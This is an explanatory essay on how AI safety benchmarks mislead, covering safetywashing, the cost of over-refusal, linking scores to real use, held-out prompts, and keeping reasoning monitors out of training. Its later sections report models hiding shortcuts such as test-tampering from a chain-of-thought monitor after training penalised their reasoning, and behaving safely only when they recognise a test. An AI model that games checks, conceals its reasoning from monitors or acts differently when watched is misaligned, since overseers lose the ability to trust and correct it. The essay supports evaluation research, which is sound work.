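An older criticism is that many safety scores measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell recount. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

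A safety score can rise because a model is more capable, without any safety work. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a safety test, up from 70 for its old one, and other models as capable as the new one also score about 80. The company would probably have got the same rise by making the model larger and doing nothing about safety.

A safety score that correlates with capability can still be useful. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which helps patients whether or not the improvement came from safety work. But the correlation makes the score poor evidence about dangers that grow with capability. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-5 is better at nearly everything, but it might be more dangerous because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

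### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test that contained only harmful requests. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it can hurt people too. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some paracetamol may need to ask what dose is dangerous, using almost the same words as someone planning an overdose.

Because harmful requests are rare, a small rise in over-refusal can affect many more people than a large improvement in catching harmful requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. An update raises its refusal rate from 90% to 99% for harmful requests and from 1% to 3% for harmless ones. The chatbot then refuses 9 more harmful requests and 1,998 more harmless ones.

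A benchmark of harmful requests would record only the improvement. Other measures count both errors, but they disagree about whether the update was a good idea:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 999 | 2,997 |
| Average of the two success rates | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Share of refusals that were justified | 8.3% | 3.2% |

The average of the success rates for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is higher for the update, because the 100 harmful requests count as much in total as the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of refusals that were justified is higher for the old version, but it doesn't measure how bad the harmful replies would have been.

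A developer can make that judgement explicit by adding up the costs:

total cost = w × (harmful requests answered) + (harmless requests refused).

The weight w is the number of wrongly refused requests that are as bad as one harmful reply. The update is worthwhile if w is above 1,998/9, or 222. Most people would put w far above 222 for instructions to make a nerve agent and far below it for a rude limerick, so no single weight suits every kind of request.

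Over-refusal is hard to measure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks. These benchmarks typically use harmless requests that look harmful, so even an accurate result would not show how many ordinary users a model refuses.

### The case for keeping scores

Many of these problems matter less when a developer compares two versions of one model. The prompts and the judge stay the same, so a judge that is too strict treats both versions the same way. If unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts rise from 20 to 50 after an update, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer can read the 50 replies to see what went wrong. If no test covers a problem, as with sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, the developer can add a test for it.

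This defence is limited because an update can change a model's style as well as its safety. If the new version gives longer explanations for its refusals, some judges will mark those explanations as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend rechecking automated judges against replies from current models.

Scores also let outsiders roughly compare models. In the crossed experiment, the same models ranked safest and least safe under nearly any reasonable choice of prompts and judge, and rankings for concrete harms such as fraud were fairly consistent. A buyer can use scores to rule out the worst options, although a difference of a few points between two middling models means little.

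A published score is also much easier to refute than an expert's general impression that a model seems safe. If a model refuses 99% of test requests for help with fraud, but its developer's investigators keep finding scams written with it, something is wrong with the test.

### Connecting scores to real use

One proposed repair is to make that comparison with real use routine. Yu and colleagues begin by asking how often people make each kind of request:

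estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × (share of real requests of that kind).

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in every 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 involved hate or toxicity. Out of every million requests, the model would therefore fail to refuse roughly 11 about self-harm and 69 involving hate or toxicity. That is a sixfold difference, although the two refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart.

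Harm depends on severity as well as exposure, because one bad reply about self-harm may do more damage than many hateful ones. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues added estimates of severity and of how many teenagers use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic each gave replies below the standard for "good" 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing between two chatbots needs the failure rate, but a regulator deciding which product to examine first needs the estimated total burden.

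These estimates depend on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help, and Yu and colleagues say the estimates do not represent observed harm. Checking them would require records of what happened afterwards, such as complaints, abuse investigations or follow-up surveys. Those records would miss people who never traced a harm to the chatbot.

Until such checks exist, Yu and colleagues suggest using safety margins, as engineers do. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes might build it for 30. Similarly, a developer could assume that a system will fail at least as often in real use as on a benchmark, and require a benchmark failure rate several times lower than the rate it considers acceptable.

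### Prompts that the model has not seen

Connecting a score to real use helps only if the score is accurate. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks they reviewed used a fixed set of data. Because models train on much of the internet, their training data may include the test prompts. A model can then learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer on others.

Held-out prompts, which the developer keeps out of training, can reveal whether a model's safety score is too high. Suppose a model refuses 99% of a benchmark's published prompts but only 91% of new ones that the same people wrote in the same way. The gap suggests that the model learned the published prompts specifically, and 91% is the better estimate of how it will behave.

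Outsiders cannot check whether a secret test's prompts are fair, so an independent body would need to hold them and publish its scoring method. New prompts also make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's, unless testers run both sets on some of the same models. A developer that uses the private score to choose which version to release is still optimising for it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training can teach models to obey safety rules only in some settings.

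### Keeping monitors out of training

Developers can also examine a model's reasoning instead of testing only its replies. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of a shortcut, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. This works only while the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

In October 2026, Google described what can happen when a model's written reasoning becomes a target. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

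*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the underlying figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by as much, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is larger because it measures how often the model used words associated with shortcuts. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

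In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. However, the evidence is limited, the run was small, and it was not part of any model Google released. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

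It is safer to use a monitor only to reject models, never to train them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a developer's training runs produce a model with a hidden fault, and that a monitor catches 90% of the faulty models with no false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged model, about 9% of those that pass will be faulty. Now suppose that training against the monitor cuts the share of faulty models to 30%, but the remaining faulty models learn to evade the monitor 80% of the time. About 26% of the models that pass will then be faulty, nearly three times the earlier share, even though fewer models are faulty overall.

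Keeping a model's written reasoning separate from its training signal is difficult in practice. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood argues that more powerful systems will need much more reliable procedures.

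A developer that keeps every monitor out of training also gives up a useful signal. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model partly on a monitor's assessment of its reasoning could make it both more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimisation was light. A developer could train on some safety signals and reserve others to check the result, but even a reserved monitor may become unreliable. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found in toy experiments that models penalised for mentioning a form of cheating in their final answers also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, which was never penalised.
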